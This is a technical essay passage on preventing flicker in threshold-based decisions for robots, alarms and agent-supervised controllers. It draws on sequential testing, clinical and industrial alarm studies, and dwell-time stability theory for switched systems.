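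Suppose that scores average 0.5 without a person and 0.6 with one, and that bell-curve noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

ℓ = 40(x − 0.55)

A score of 0.6 adds 2 to the log odds that a person is present, and a score of 0.5 subtracts 2. If the chances of a person arriving or leaving are both 0.001 per frame, a long run of scores at 0.5 brings the probability of a person down to about 0.02%. Four frames at 0.6 then raise it to 0.8%, 7%, 35% and 80% in turn. A robot that stops above 50% does not stop for a single score of 0.6 but stops at the fourth in a row. The chance of an arrival keeps the probability from sinking below about 0.02%, so the robot responds just as quickly after an hour of empty pavement.

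A single score of 0.9 would add 14 to the log odds and stop the robot immediately. Stopping is correct if somebody has stepped into plain view, but not if the detector has glitched. If the engineer adds glitches to the noise model, a score of 0.9 barely changes the log odds unless the model also includes a separate state for a person in plain view. Correlated noise is also a problem, because a filter that assumes independence counts nearly the same evidence again in every frame.

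In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to watch when the situation is fixed and only unknown. His test adds up ℓ frame by frame and stops at one of two boundaries:

upper: log((1 − β)/α)  lower: log(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss. With both at 1%, the boundaries are 4.6 and −4.6. If a person raises the average score by one standard deviation, the test takes about 10 frames on average, while a test with a fixed number of frames needs 22 for the same error rates. The test ends early when the scores are clear and takes long only when they are ambiguous.

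Wald's test assumes that nobody arrives while it runs. If it simply kept adding, an hour of evidence for an empty pavement would have to be undone before the robot stopped. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, from 1954, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero:

G_new = max(0, G_old + ℓ)

The robot stops when G reaches a limit h. False alarms are then at least e^h frames apart on average, and the delay is roughly h/D, where D is the average of ℓ once a person is there, as in the lower bound that Xie and colleagues set out. For one false stop an hour, h is log 36,000, or 10.5. With D = 0.5 the delay is about 21 frames, which matches the bound. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, provided the noise is independent and the engineer knows its distribution. Making false alarms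 ten times rarer adds about 2.3/D frames to the delay, which is 4.6 frames for D = 0.5 and 1.2 for D = 2.

For the step from 0.5 to 0.6, D is 2, and a cumulative sum needs about five frames, compared with 44 for hysteresis at the same false-stop rate. But the sum grows only while scores average above 0.55. If a person raises the average only to 0.54, the robot might never stop, so the engineer has to design for the smallest change that matters.

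### What alarm studies found

Factories and hospitals have used bands and timers for decades on measurements such as pressure or blood oxygen. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's score, because in both cases a noisy number crosses a fixed limit.

Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, modelled an alarm that turns on after n consecutive samples above a threshold and turns off after n consecutive samples below it. The threshold is 0.67. Normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty readings have a mean of 2. The published delays are based on a variance of 2 for faulty readings, but the published error rates fit a standard deviation of 2. The last column gives the delays recalculated with a standard deviation of 2, to match the error rates.

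| Samples in a row | False alarms and missed alarms, each | Published delay (samples) | Recalculated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 | 11.4 |

Adnan and colleagues chose n = 4 to keep missed alarms to at most 3% and the delay to at most six samples. With the recalculated delays, no timer in the table meets both limits. Their model assumes independent samples.

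Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, lists the settings that industry standards recommend. The band, or deadband, is 5% for flow and level, 2% for pressure and 1% for temperature. The timers are 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for temperature and level. These defaults do not suit every signal. One real flow sensor had a band of 23% and still raised 75 alarms in an hour, although the acceptable rate under the standard is about six an hour for an operator's whole workload. Moving the alarm limit from 12 to 16.5 with the same band reduced the count to 47. Most of the alarms came from a stretch in which the signal swung too widely for any sensible band. A formula that ignored correlation estimated the sensor's chattering index, a measure of rapid repeats, at 0.12, but the real value was 0.09.

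The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often the system decides. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) works this out for a plant monitor that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. At ten frames a second, the delivery robot makes 864,000 decisions a day, so even 0.1% means 864 false positives a day before any filtering.

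*RESCUE* (2026) quantifies the harm from false alarms in monitors that interrupt a robot when its task seems to be failing. One monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, caught 87.9% of failures. Its false-alarm rate on new episodes was 7.25%, but interrupting the robot was worthwhile only at rates below 1.01%. On another robot model, the false-alarm rate was 7.04% and interrupting was worthwhile only below 0.45%. An engineer who sets a limit such as h therefore needs to know what the alarm triggers and how much harm each interruption does.

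Filtering each alarm separately also doesn't stop related alarms from going off together. *OperAItor* (2026) tests language-model agents that run a chemical process with 22 alarms, each with its own hysteresis. A single equipment fault can set off several of them at once, and the agents have to find the common cause.

*Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) summarises a study in which observers sat in intensive-care rooms for 200 hours and logged 1,214 alarms. Staff acted on 23% of them within five minutes. Half the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, so a 14-second delay before sounding would have removed 51% of the alarms that staff did not respond to, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. Pierson asks whether such a delay is safe, and suggests that alarms for events such as a stopped heart should sound immediately.

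Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, simulated oxygen alarms on 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table shows alarms per patient per day.

| Delay before the alarm | Below 81% | Below 83% | Below 85% | Below 87% | Below 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
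| 30 s | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 s | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 33% to 44% of the alarms. Lowering the threshold by two points removes more than half at a 20-second delay, so the threshold's distance from typical readings matters more than the timer, as it did for flips. Welch and colleagues worked for a company that makes monitors, and they did not check whether the suppressed alarms mattered. At another hospital, their settings gave nearly the same total, 10.6 alarms a day against 10.3. The match is weaker than it looks, because that hospital had about a third as many oxygen alarms and four times as many blood-pressure alarms.

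In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) replayed 44,900 hours of recordings from 962 patient records. Lowering the alarm threshold from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%, but because both settings changed at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. At the original settings, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the alarms, and 61% of three-hour periods had none. Lansdowne and colleagues point out that a deteriorating patient's oxygen can hover around the limit and set off the alarm repeatedly. In that case, the repeated alarms are a warning, and a longer delay might suppress them.

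Averaging did less well than waiting in *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia*, which simulated home monitors for 20 infants with lung disease. Longer delays reduced alarms at every oxygen limit. But with a 90% limit and no delay, averaging over 16 seconds instead of 8 made no significant difference. Oxygen dips longer than both averaging periods would explain this. However, 20 infants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

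Some monitors wait less time before raising an alarm when the reading is more severe. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* describes a ward system that raises an alarm after 60 minutes below 92% oxygen, 10 minutes below 88%, 5 minutes below 85% and 1 minute below 80%. Like Page's sum, this rule reacts faster to stronger evidence.

Nearly all of these reductions were measured by replaying recordings, which shows how many alarms disappear but not how many emergencies staff would have noticed late. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications on quieter intensive care and found that benefits varied and that direct evidence on how well staff monitor patients was limited.

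### Joining smoothing to hysteresis

Neither hysteresis on raw scores nor smoothing with a single threshold can limit the flip rate for every input, but together they can.

Suppose an exponential average S sets the mode to "stop" when it reaches 0.7 and to "go" when it falls below 0.4. All raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so the fastest way down is a run of zeros, each of which multiplies S by 1 − w. Falling from at least 0.7 to below 0.4 therefore takes more than

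log(0.7/0.4) / −log(1 − w) frames

This is 2.5 for w = 0.2 and 10.9 for w = 0.05, so it takes at least 3 or 11 whole frames. The fastest way up is a run of ones, each of which multiplies the distance between S and 1 by 1 − w. That distance has to shrink from more than 0.6 to at most 0.3, which takes more than

log(0.6/0.3) / −log(1 − w) frames

This is 3.1 or 13.5, so at least 4 or 14 whole frames. A full cycle from "stop" to "go" and back therefore takes at least 7 frames at w = 0.2 (0.7 seconds at ten frames a second) and 25 frames at w = 0.05 (2.5 seconds).

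This guarantee holds for any scores between 0 and 1 as long as the frame rate is steady, whereas the one Wong and colleagues proved for a band requires a limit on the score's error. Because it assumes a steady frame rate, this guarantee does not carry over directly to a language-model agent whose steps vary in length. It limits how often the mode changes but does not ensure that any particular change is correct.

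Smoothing also allows a narrower band. With independent noise of 0.05, w = 0.2 and thresholds of 0.433 and 0.567, a score averaging 0.5 causes a false change about once an hour. When the average rises to 0.6, the robot stops after about half a second, compared with 4.4 seconds using thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the raw score. But if the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the narrower thresholds are only 1.6 standard deviations from the average instead of four, and false changes become frequent again.

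### A delay budget

The smoothing that lengthens the cycle also delays the response. When the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, S reaches 1 − (1 − w)^k after k frames. S passes 0.7 after 6 frames at w = 0.2 and after 24 frames at w = 0.05. At ten frames a second, the car in Tempe, travelling at 44 miles an hour, would cover about 12 metres in 6 frames and about 47 metres in 24. The delivery robot would cover 0.9 and 3.6 metres in the same times.

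The delay is shortest when the score jumps to 1. If the score rises only to 0.75, S takes 53 frames to reach 0.7 at w = 0.05, and the car travels more than 100 metres in that time. If the score rises only to 0.65, S never reaches 0.7.

It is therefore safer to choose the delay first and work out w from it. Suppose the classifier can recognise a person 60 metres ahead of that car. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 28 metres, and the car travels another 10 metres during the half second needed for computing and for the brakes to respond. That leaves 22 metres, or 11 frames, for smoothing. The smallest weight that passes 0.7 within 11 frames after a jump to 1 is about 0.104. Rounding up to 0.11 gives a minimum cycle of 11 frames. If the minimum cycle must be 25 frames, the car has to drive more slowly or recognise people from farther away.

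Using different weights for rising and falling scores eases the conflict. For example, S could move with w = 0.2 when the new score is higher and with w = 0.05 when it is lower. A jump from 0 to 1 still takes 6 frames to cause a stop, but a full cycle now takes at least 4 + 11 = 15 frames. The robot also stops for a person whom the detector finds only in every other frame, with scores alternating between 1 and 0, because S ends up between 0.79 and 0.83. With w = 0.2 in both directions, S would end up alternating between 0.44 and 0.56, which is inside the band, so a robot that was driving would keep driving. The drawback is that false detections also stop the robot more easily. A shadow that scores 1 in about 37% of frames and 0 in the rest is enough to stop it, whereas with equal weights the shadow would have to score 1 in about 70% of frames.

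## When switching makes stable controllers unstable

A hold timer or a smoothed score limits how often the mode changes, but how rare the changes need to be depends on what the modes do. Each mode may be a controller, a program that keeps correcting a machine's motion. Two controllers that each bring the machine back on course when used alone can drive it further and further off when a rule alternates between them.

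Engineers call such a machine a switched system, meaning a set of dynamical systems and a rule that selects which one is active. A system is stable if small deviations from its target stay small and die out. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) give the example of a manual car, whose speed responds to the accelerator differently in each gear. They explain that switching between stable systems can cause instability, though not if the switching is slow enough, and that the right switching can sometimes stabilise systems that are unstable on their own.

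### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Suppose the delivery robot has to follow a painted line. Let x₁ be its sideways distance from the line and x₂ its heading relative to the line, both in suitable units. In "creep" mode it drives slowly and steers hard. In "cruise" mode it drives ten times as fast and steers a tenth as hard. With a prime for the rate of change per second, the equations are

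creep: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

cruise: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

The coefficient matrices are A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] for creep and A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]] for cruise. In either mode alone, the robot weaves across the line. Each full weave takes 2π/√10 = 1.99 seconds and shrinks the swing to 82% of its previous size.

Now let a rule select "creep" while the robot is heading back towards the line (x₁x₂ is negative) and "cruise" the rest of the time. The robot starts on the line with a heading of 1. Cruise mode gives

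x₁ = √10 · e^(−0.1t) · sin(√10 t) and x₂ = e^(−0.1t) · cos(√10 t)

After a quarter of a weave, at 0.497 seconds, the heading is zero and the distance is √10 × 0.95 = 3.0. The robot then turns back, so the rule selects "creep". Over the next quarter, the hard steering converts the distance of 3.0 into a heading of −9.1, three times as large in magnitude.

| Time | Mode just before | Distance x₁ | Heading x₂ |
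|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 s | cruise | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 s | creep | 0 | −9.1 |
| 1.49 s | cruise | −27 | 0 |
| 1.99 s | creep | 0 | 82 |

The deviation triples every half second. The robot moves away from the line quickly, and on the way back it steers so hard that it crosses at a steeper angle each time. If the rule selects "creep" on the way out and "cruise" on the way back, the same two modes shrink the deviation to 30% of its previous size every half second. The equations describe only small deviations. As the swings grew, a real robot would run off the pavement or reach the limits of its steering.

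The rule can cause this without tracking the line. A timer that switches modes every 0.497 seconds makes the robot diverge from almost any starting point. Switching every 0.993 seconds is harmless because each mode then completes exactly half a weave, which reverses the signs of x₁ and x₂ and shrinks both by about 9%. A classifier could also produce the harmful pattern, because a camera fixed to the robot turns with it, so the score can rise and fall in step with the weaving.

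### Lyapunov functions

Following every possible pattern of changes by hand is hopeless. The usual shortcut is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it decreases steadily, the system settles. For creep mode, take

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂²

The rate of change of V₁ is 20x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′. Substituting the equations for creep cancels the two x₁x₂ terms and leaves −2x₁² − 0.2x₂², which is −0.2V₁. V₁ therefore shrinks by about 18% a second wherever the robot is. For cruise mode, V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² shrinks at the same rate. The plain squared distance x₁² + x₂² would not work for either mode because it rises during part of each weave.

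If one function falls in every mode, engineers call it a common Lyapunov function, and no pattern of switching can then make the system diverge. The table shows that creep and cruise have no such function. But suppose the engineer redesigns the steering so that it gets ten times stronger when the robot drives ten times faster:

slow: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

fast: x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

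Now x₁² + x₂² shrinks at a rate of 0.2 in both modes, and the robot can change mode in every frame and stay on course. This remedy adds no detection delay, so it is worth trying before a timer.

Vu and Morgansen (2009), in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, use a common function to analyse a network of agents. Each agent moves its value towards those of its neighbours while the links between agents keep changing. If every pattern of links connects the whole group and gives each agent the same number of neighbours, the common function, which is the sum of squared differences from the group's average, falls under all of them. The agents then reach agreement however often the links change, provided messages arrive quickly enough.

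### How far apart the changes must be

Without a common function, each mode can still have its own. At a change from creep to cruise, the measure of deviation passes from V₁ to V₂. When the robot is on the line, V₂ is ten times V₁, and when its heading is zero, V₂ is a tenth of V₁. Let μ be the largest factor by which a change can raise the measure, here 10, and let λ be the rate at which the measure falls between changes, here 0.2 per second. After T seconds and N changes,

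V(T) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−λT) · V(0)

The deviation dies out if the decay outweighs the jumps. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limit the number of changes in any stretch of T seconds to

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, is an allowance for short bursts. Putting this limit into the inequality for V gives

V(T) ≤ μ^N₀ · e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ)T) · V(0)

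The exponent is negative if τ is longer than (ln μ)/λ. For creep and cruise, that is (ln 10)/0.2 = 11.5 seconds. Hespanha and Morse proved that switching among any finite set of stable linear modes is stable if the average dwell time is long enough, whatever the chatter bound.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the robot still settles with a timer of 0.993 seconds, which violates the condition by a wide margin. But the minimum time that guarantees stability for every switching pattern could hardly be shorter for this pair. A timer of 11.42 seconds gives each mode 23 quarter-weaves, so if every change happens when the robot is at the worst point, the measure grows by 1.8% per change and the robot slowly diverges.

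The condition on τ does not include the chatter bound N₀, but N₀ affects how far the robot strays before it settles. With N₀ = 3, the measure may first rise a thousandfold. In the table, three changes in two seconds raised the measure from 10 to about 6,700, and the bound gives the same 672-fold rise once its decay factor is included. Even if the robot is proven to return to the line eventually, it could first leave a pavement that is only a metre wide, so an engineer has to check the size of the largest burst of changes as well as the long-run average.

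A timer that forces a minimum time between all changes is a stricter rule than a minimum average time, and the two need different values. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show this with another pair of stable modes, for which they proved that a minimum of 2.1 seconds between changes is safe. When the system repeatedly spends 1.11 seconds in one mode and 4.71 in the other, the average is 2.9 seconds, but the deviation grows by almost 10% per cycle. The long stay raises the average enough to permit the short stay, which causes the growth. The shortest average that they computed to be safe was 5.5 seconds, 2.6 times the safe minimum for a timer. So a proof that a two-second hold timer is safe no longer applies if someone replaces the timer with a limit of 30 changes a minute.

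Della Rossa and Tanwani also proved that the method of separate Lyapunov functions has suitable functions to find exactly when the system has a strong form of stability, in which the bound on the deviation depends on the number of changes so far. Much of the method's conservatism in practice therefore comes from searching only among simple functions, such as weighted sums of squares. Their paper leaves as an open conjecture whether this strong form is the same as ordinary stability under an average dwell time.

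### When the changes come at random

Flicker from sensor noise has no reason to follow the robot's position. Suppose that mode changes arrive at random, independently of the robot's state and of each other, at an average rate of q per second. The number of changes N in T seconds then follows a Poisson distribution, for which the average of μᴺ is e^((μ − 1)qT). The earlier inequality becomes

average of V(T) ≤ e^((μ − 1)qT − λT) · V(0)

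This falls if the mean interval between changes, 1/q, is longer than (μ − 1)/λ, which is 9/0.2 = 45 seconds for creep and cruise. In *On Stability of Randomly Switched Nonlinear Systems*, Chatterjee and Liberzon (2007) proved a more general version that also covers nonlinear modes and modes with different switching rates. They showed that the system then settles with probability 1.

Random changes need a mean interval of 45 seconds, while the worst possible pattern needs only 11.5. This is because a random process occasionally produces many changes close together, even when the mean interval is long. No fixed chatter bound covers these bursts, and each change in a burst can multiply the measure by ten, so a few rare runs dominate the average.

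A weaker condition is enough if only almost every run has to settle. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2017) derived one from the law of large numbers in *Stability Analysis for Continuous-Time Switched Systems with Stochastic Switching Signals*. Over a long run, the number of changes per second approaches q, so μᴺ grows roughly like e^(qT · ln μ), and the system settles with probability 1 if the mean interval exceeds ln μ/λ, which is again 11.5 seconds. With a mean interval of 20 seconds, the bound for a typical run shrinks by 8% a second, while the bound for the average grows by 28% a second.

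For memoryless random switching between linear modes, *Mean uniformly stable function and its application to almost sure stability analysis* (2024) notes that stability on average implies stability of almost every run, but not the reverse. For nonlinear modes, neither kind of stability implies the other in general. Knowing how a typical run behaves may be enough for someone with one robot, but an operator with ten thousand robots will also encounter the rare runs.

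Both conditions assume that every change raises the measure tenfold, which random changes seldom do. The robot weaves several times between changes, so a random change is about equally likely to come at any point of the weave. The factor by which a change multiplies the measure then varies between 0.1 and 10 and averages 5.05, so the requirement for the average falls from 45 seconds to 4.05/0.2, or about 20 seconds. For a typical run, the requirement depends instead on the average logarithm of the factor, which is 1.11, so it is 1.11/0.2, or about 5.5 seconds.

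| Changes | Interval that guarantees settling | Actual limit for creep and cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, average interval | 11.5 s | 11.4 to 11.5 s |
| Random, almost every run settles | 11.5 s | about 5.5 s |
| Random, the average settles | 45 s | about 20 s |

Extremely fast random switching is also harmless, because the system then behaves like the average of the two modes, which is stable. Solving the equations for the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² shows that the average deviation of this pair grows when the mean interval between switches is from about 0.005 to 20 seconds. A score centred on its threshold flips every 0.2 to 2 seconds, depending on how similar successive frames are, which is well inside the harmful range.

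### Hysteresis on accumulated error

Hespanha and Morse developed their result for a machine whose behaviour the engineer knows only roughly. The engineer prepares m models of the machine and one controller for each. While the machine runs, a supervising program compares each model's predictions with what happens and keeps a running total of the model's squared errors, in which old errors gradually fade. To prevent flicker, the program uses scale-independent hysteresis, switching to the controller whose model has the lowest total only when the current model's total is at least 1 + h times as large, where h is a positive constant.

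This rule does not force any minimum time between changes, but Hespanha and Morse showed that it limits their number. Multiplying every total by e^(2λ_f·t), where 2λ_f is the rate at which old errors fade, gives scaled totals that can never decrease. Because the ratio between two totals stays the same, the program's choices do too. Let π(t) be any one of the scaled totals at time t, and let π_min(t₀) be the smallest of them at an earlier time t₀. The number of changes between the two times is at most

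1 + m + (m / log(1 + h)) · log(π(t) / π_min(t₀))

Roughly speaking, the totals have to grow by another factor of 1 + h before the program can go round the controllers again. With limited noise, the scaled total of the correct model grows no faster than e^(2λ_f·t) in the long run. The logarithm then grows in proportion to time, and the average dwell time is

log(1 + h) / (2λ_f · m)

With two controllers and h = 1, the supervisor switches only when the current model's total error is twice the other's. To reach 11.5 seconds, 2λ_f must be about 0.03 per second, so errors fade over roughly 33 seconds. This long memory provides stability but makes the supervisor slow to react when the machine itself changes.

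Earlier proofs for hysteresis relied on showing that switching eventually stops, which it generally does not when there is noise. Hespanha and Morse's proof allows switching to continue forever. But its bound depends on scaled totals that never decrease, so it does not carry over to a classifier's raw score, which can rise or fall from one frame to the next.

They also warn against forcing a dwell time, because a timer keeps even a wrong controller running for the full minimum time. A linear system can grow only exponentially during that time, but a nonlinear one can reach infinity in a finite time, which control theorists call finite escape. Suppose the wrong controller makes a deviation x grow according to x′ = x². Starting from 1, x equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. A timer that holds this controller for 11.5 seconds would prevent the supervisor from switching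 in time. Hysteresis on the accumulated error can instead let the supervisor leave the controller as soon as its errors grow large.

The same danger applies to a robot's emergency brake, which no dwell time should delay. Exempting the brake need not invalidate the proof. If an emergency stop latches until someone resets it, and the deviation cannot grow while the robot stands still, each stop adds only two switches, one into the stop and one out of it. If stops are rare, they barely affect the average.

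### Delay and adaptation

The conditions so far assume that the controller changes at the same instant as the dynamics of the machine it controls. That is often false when a classifier has to detect the change. When a robot drives from dry pavement onto ice, its dynamics change immediately, but its dry-pavement controller stays active throughout the classifier's detection delay.

Vu and Morgansen count the machine's change and the controller's later change as two separate events. Their sufficient average dwell time doubles as a result, from ln μ/λ to 2 ln μ/λ, which for the values μ = 10 and λ = 0.2 would be 23 seconds. The delay must also be a small enough share of the dwell time, less than

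λ / (λ + λ_u)

where λ_u is the rate at which the measure can grow while machine and controller do not match. If it grows at 0.6 per second with the wrong controller and falls at 0.2 with the right one, the delay must be less than a quarter of the average dwell time. This gives a reason, separate from the risk of collision, to keep detection fast. Smoothing reduces the number of changes but lengthens each period with the wrong controller.

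AI agents add further sources of delay. Eslami and Yu (March 2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that supervises a machine and may tune a controller's settings, pick a different controller, call outside tools or change the goal while the machine runs. They treat all of these as draws on one margin, the rate λ at which deviations die out when nothing changes. In its simplest form, their condition for the average dwell time is

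τ > ln μ / (λ − a − d)

Here a is the reduction in the margin due to adaptation, which grows with how fast the agent retunes the controller. The term d is the reduction due to delay, which is proportional to the total time the agent spends sensing, reasoning and calling tools. When the agent also rearranges the parts of the control software or revises its goal, further terms are subtracted from the same margin.

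Eslami and Yu tested this on a small simulated system with λ = 0.609 and μ = 2.2. Without adaptation or delay, the formula requires 1.30 seconds between changes. In one test with modest adaptation and a 0.03-second delay, a is 0.12 and d is 0.075, which raises the requirement to 1.9 seconds. In this system d is 2.5 times the delay in seconds, so a delay of about 0.24 seconds uses up the margin by itself, and the theorem cannot guarantee stability for any dwell time. An agent that waits a second or more for a language model's answer would far exceed that limit. It would have to leave the fast corrections to an ordinary controller and supervise a slower process, for which a second matters less.

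The simulation supports the formula less firmly than Eslami and Yu suggest. They put the measured boundary between stable and unstable runs at about 1.2 seconds in the text but at about 1.35 in the chart's caption, and the formula's value of 1.30 lies between the two. A boundary of 1.2 would fit the theorem, since a sufficient condition can be stricter than necessary, but at 1.35 some runs would have diverged despite meeting that condition.

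The constants are a likely source of trouble. The value 0.609 is the slower mode's decay rate without delayed feedback, but the simulated equations include that feedback. With the feedback included at zero delay, the slower mode decays at only about 0.10 per second, and the formula gives a required time of 7.7 seconds for the same μ. The agreement with 1.30 may therefore be partly due to chance.

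The test of the combined formula compares two extreme cases. The margin left after all deductions was 0.217 in the stable case and −4.662 in the unstable one, where adaptation alone subtracted more than four times the whole margin. The formula predicted both outcomes correctly, but a much cruder rule would have too.

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to estimate for a system that includes a language model, and that their theory leaves out errors in how the agent interprets language or images. They also note that if one agent tunes the controllers, another selects them and a third revises the goal, no single agent can check the sum of their effects, so they need a shared budget or a supervisor.

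### Does a classifier's score change slowly enough?

Eslami and Yu propose replacing the timer with hysteresis on a decision score that the agent computes. If the score moves by at most M per second and the hysteresis band has width B, changes in the decision are at least B/M seconds apart. Wong and colleagues proved the same guarantee with an allowance for error. Eslami and Yu's version assumes that the score is a smooth function of the state of the machine and the agent, and that this state changes smoothly.

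A raw classifier score violates the assumption because sensor noise, a passing shadow or a leaf in front of the lens can change it between two frames, however smoothly the robot moves. In the ten scores from the pedestrian behind the van, the largest step is 0.08, or 0.8 per second at ten frames a second. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives at least 0.25 seconds between changes. If a detector loses an object and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in one frame, the rate is 8 per second and the formula gives 0.025 seconds. That is less than the time between frames, so it does not rule out a change at every frame. For the same thresholds to guarantee 11.5 seconds between changes, the score could move by no more than 0.017 per second.

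An exponential average can meet the assumption, because a score between 0 and 1 can move the average by at most its weight w in each frame. With w = 0.05, that is 0.5 per second, so changes between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 are at least 0.6 seconds apart. The exact minimum for two changes with these settings is 2.5 seconds, about twice the 1.2 seconds this bound gives, because the average slows down as it approaches the score.

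Guaranteeing the two dwell times through smoothing alone delays the response to a person. The table shows what this requires with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 at ten frames a second.

| System | Average dwell time needed | Weight w | Time to react when the score jumps from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami and Yu's simulation | 1.30 s | 0.047 | about 2.5 s |
| Creep and cruise | 11.5 s | 0.0054 | about 22 s |

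A 22-second wait is unacceptable for a decision to brake, but it could be acceptable for a decision about the road surface or about which of two steering controllers suits the current load. A robot can use the heavily smoothed score for those decisions and a faster path for braking. For creep and cruise, redesigning the steering so that both modes share a Lyapunov function is much better than waiting 22 seconds.

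### When there is no stability to lose

All of these conditions assume that the modes have the same target, but many pairs of modes do not. The target speed is 1.5 metres a second in "go" and zero in "stop", so no single speed is a resting point for both. If the robot's speed always moves directly towards the target of the active mode, it stays between zero and 1.5 metres a second whatever the classifier does, so flicker cannot make it diverge. Flicker still makes the robot jerk, wears out its brakes and may leave it standing in the road. The steering could still diverge if it changes along with the speed.

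Other decisions do not control a continuously changing system. If a filter alternates between blocking and allowing similar messages, one decision does not push the next message further from a target, so there is no dwell time to calculate. The total damage is the number of changes multiplied by the damage from each. As with Dixit's trigger prices, the economic question is then whether avoiding a change is worth the damage from staying in the wrong mode.

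A system made only of software can still have something that accumulates, such as a queue. Suppose ten requests a second arrive at a service that handles 15 a second when a rule allows it to work and none when the rule blocks it. The queue grows without limit if the rule allows work less than two thirds of the time, however rarely the mode changes. If the service also needs a second to restart after each block, frequent switching can make the queue grow even when the rule allows work three quarters of the time. With six seconds of permission followed by two of blocking, the service works for only five seconds in every eight, which is less than two thirds, and the queue grows. With 60 seconds of permission and 20 of blocking, it works for 59 in every 80, and the queue clears.

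## When the decision changes what the classifier sees next

A system can flicker without noise if its own action moves the score back across the threshold, as happened when braking tipped the delivery robot's camera down. The flicker rate depends on how fast the score moves and how long the system takes to respond.

### A loop without noise

Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per second in "go" and falls by 0.5 per second in "stop", and the robot responds 0.1 seconds after the score crosses a threshold. With a single threshold at 0.5, the rising score reaches 0.55 before the brakes take effect. It falls back to 0.5 in another 0.1 seconds, continues to 0.45 before the robot starts moving, and then climbs to 0.5 again. Each cycle takes 0.4 seconds and includes two mode changes.

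With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the score also has to cross the band twice per cycle, which takes 0.4 seconds each time. The period is then 1.2 seconds. For a delay d, a band of width B and a score that moves at speed v,

period = 4d + 2B/v

Hysteresis therefore slows the oscillation without ending it. Waiting and averaging do the same, because in this loop they act as extra delay.

| Rule | Range of the score | Period | Mode changes per second |
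|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 s | 5 |
| Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| One threshold and a 0.2-second confirmation timer | 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| One threshold on a nine-frame average | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.0 s | 1 |

Each remedy that slows the loop also makes the score swing further. None could slow it enough for the creep and cruise steering modes, which need about 11.5 seconds between changes. That interval would require a band 5.65 wide, but the whole scale is only 1 wide.

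The same overshoot occurs in real hardware. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) describes a motor test that deliberately uses such an oscillation to measure the play between gears. The controller's thresholds were ±0.1 radians per second, but delay caused it to switch at about ±0.2. The cycle stayed steady, with almost no drift.

A real score would not rise forever. In the original example, it settled at 0.6 while the robot rolled and at 0.4 while the robot stood. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 would end that loop, because the score could not reach either one. But the robot would then stay in whichever mode it was in, including "go" with a person ahead.

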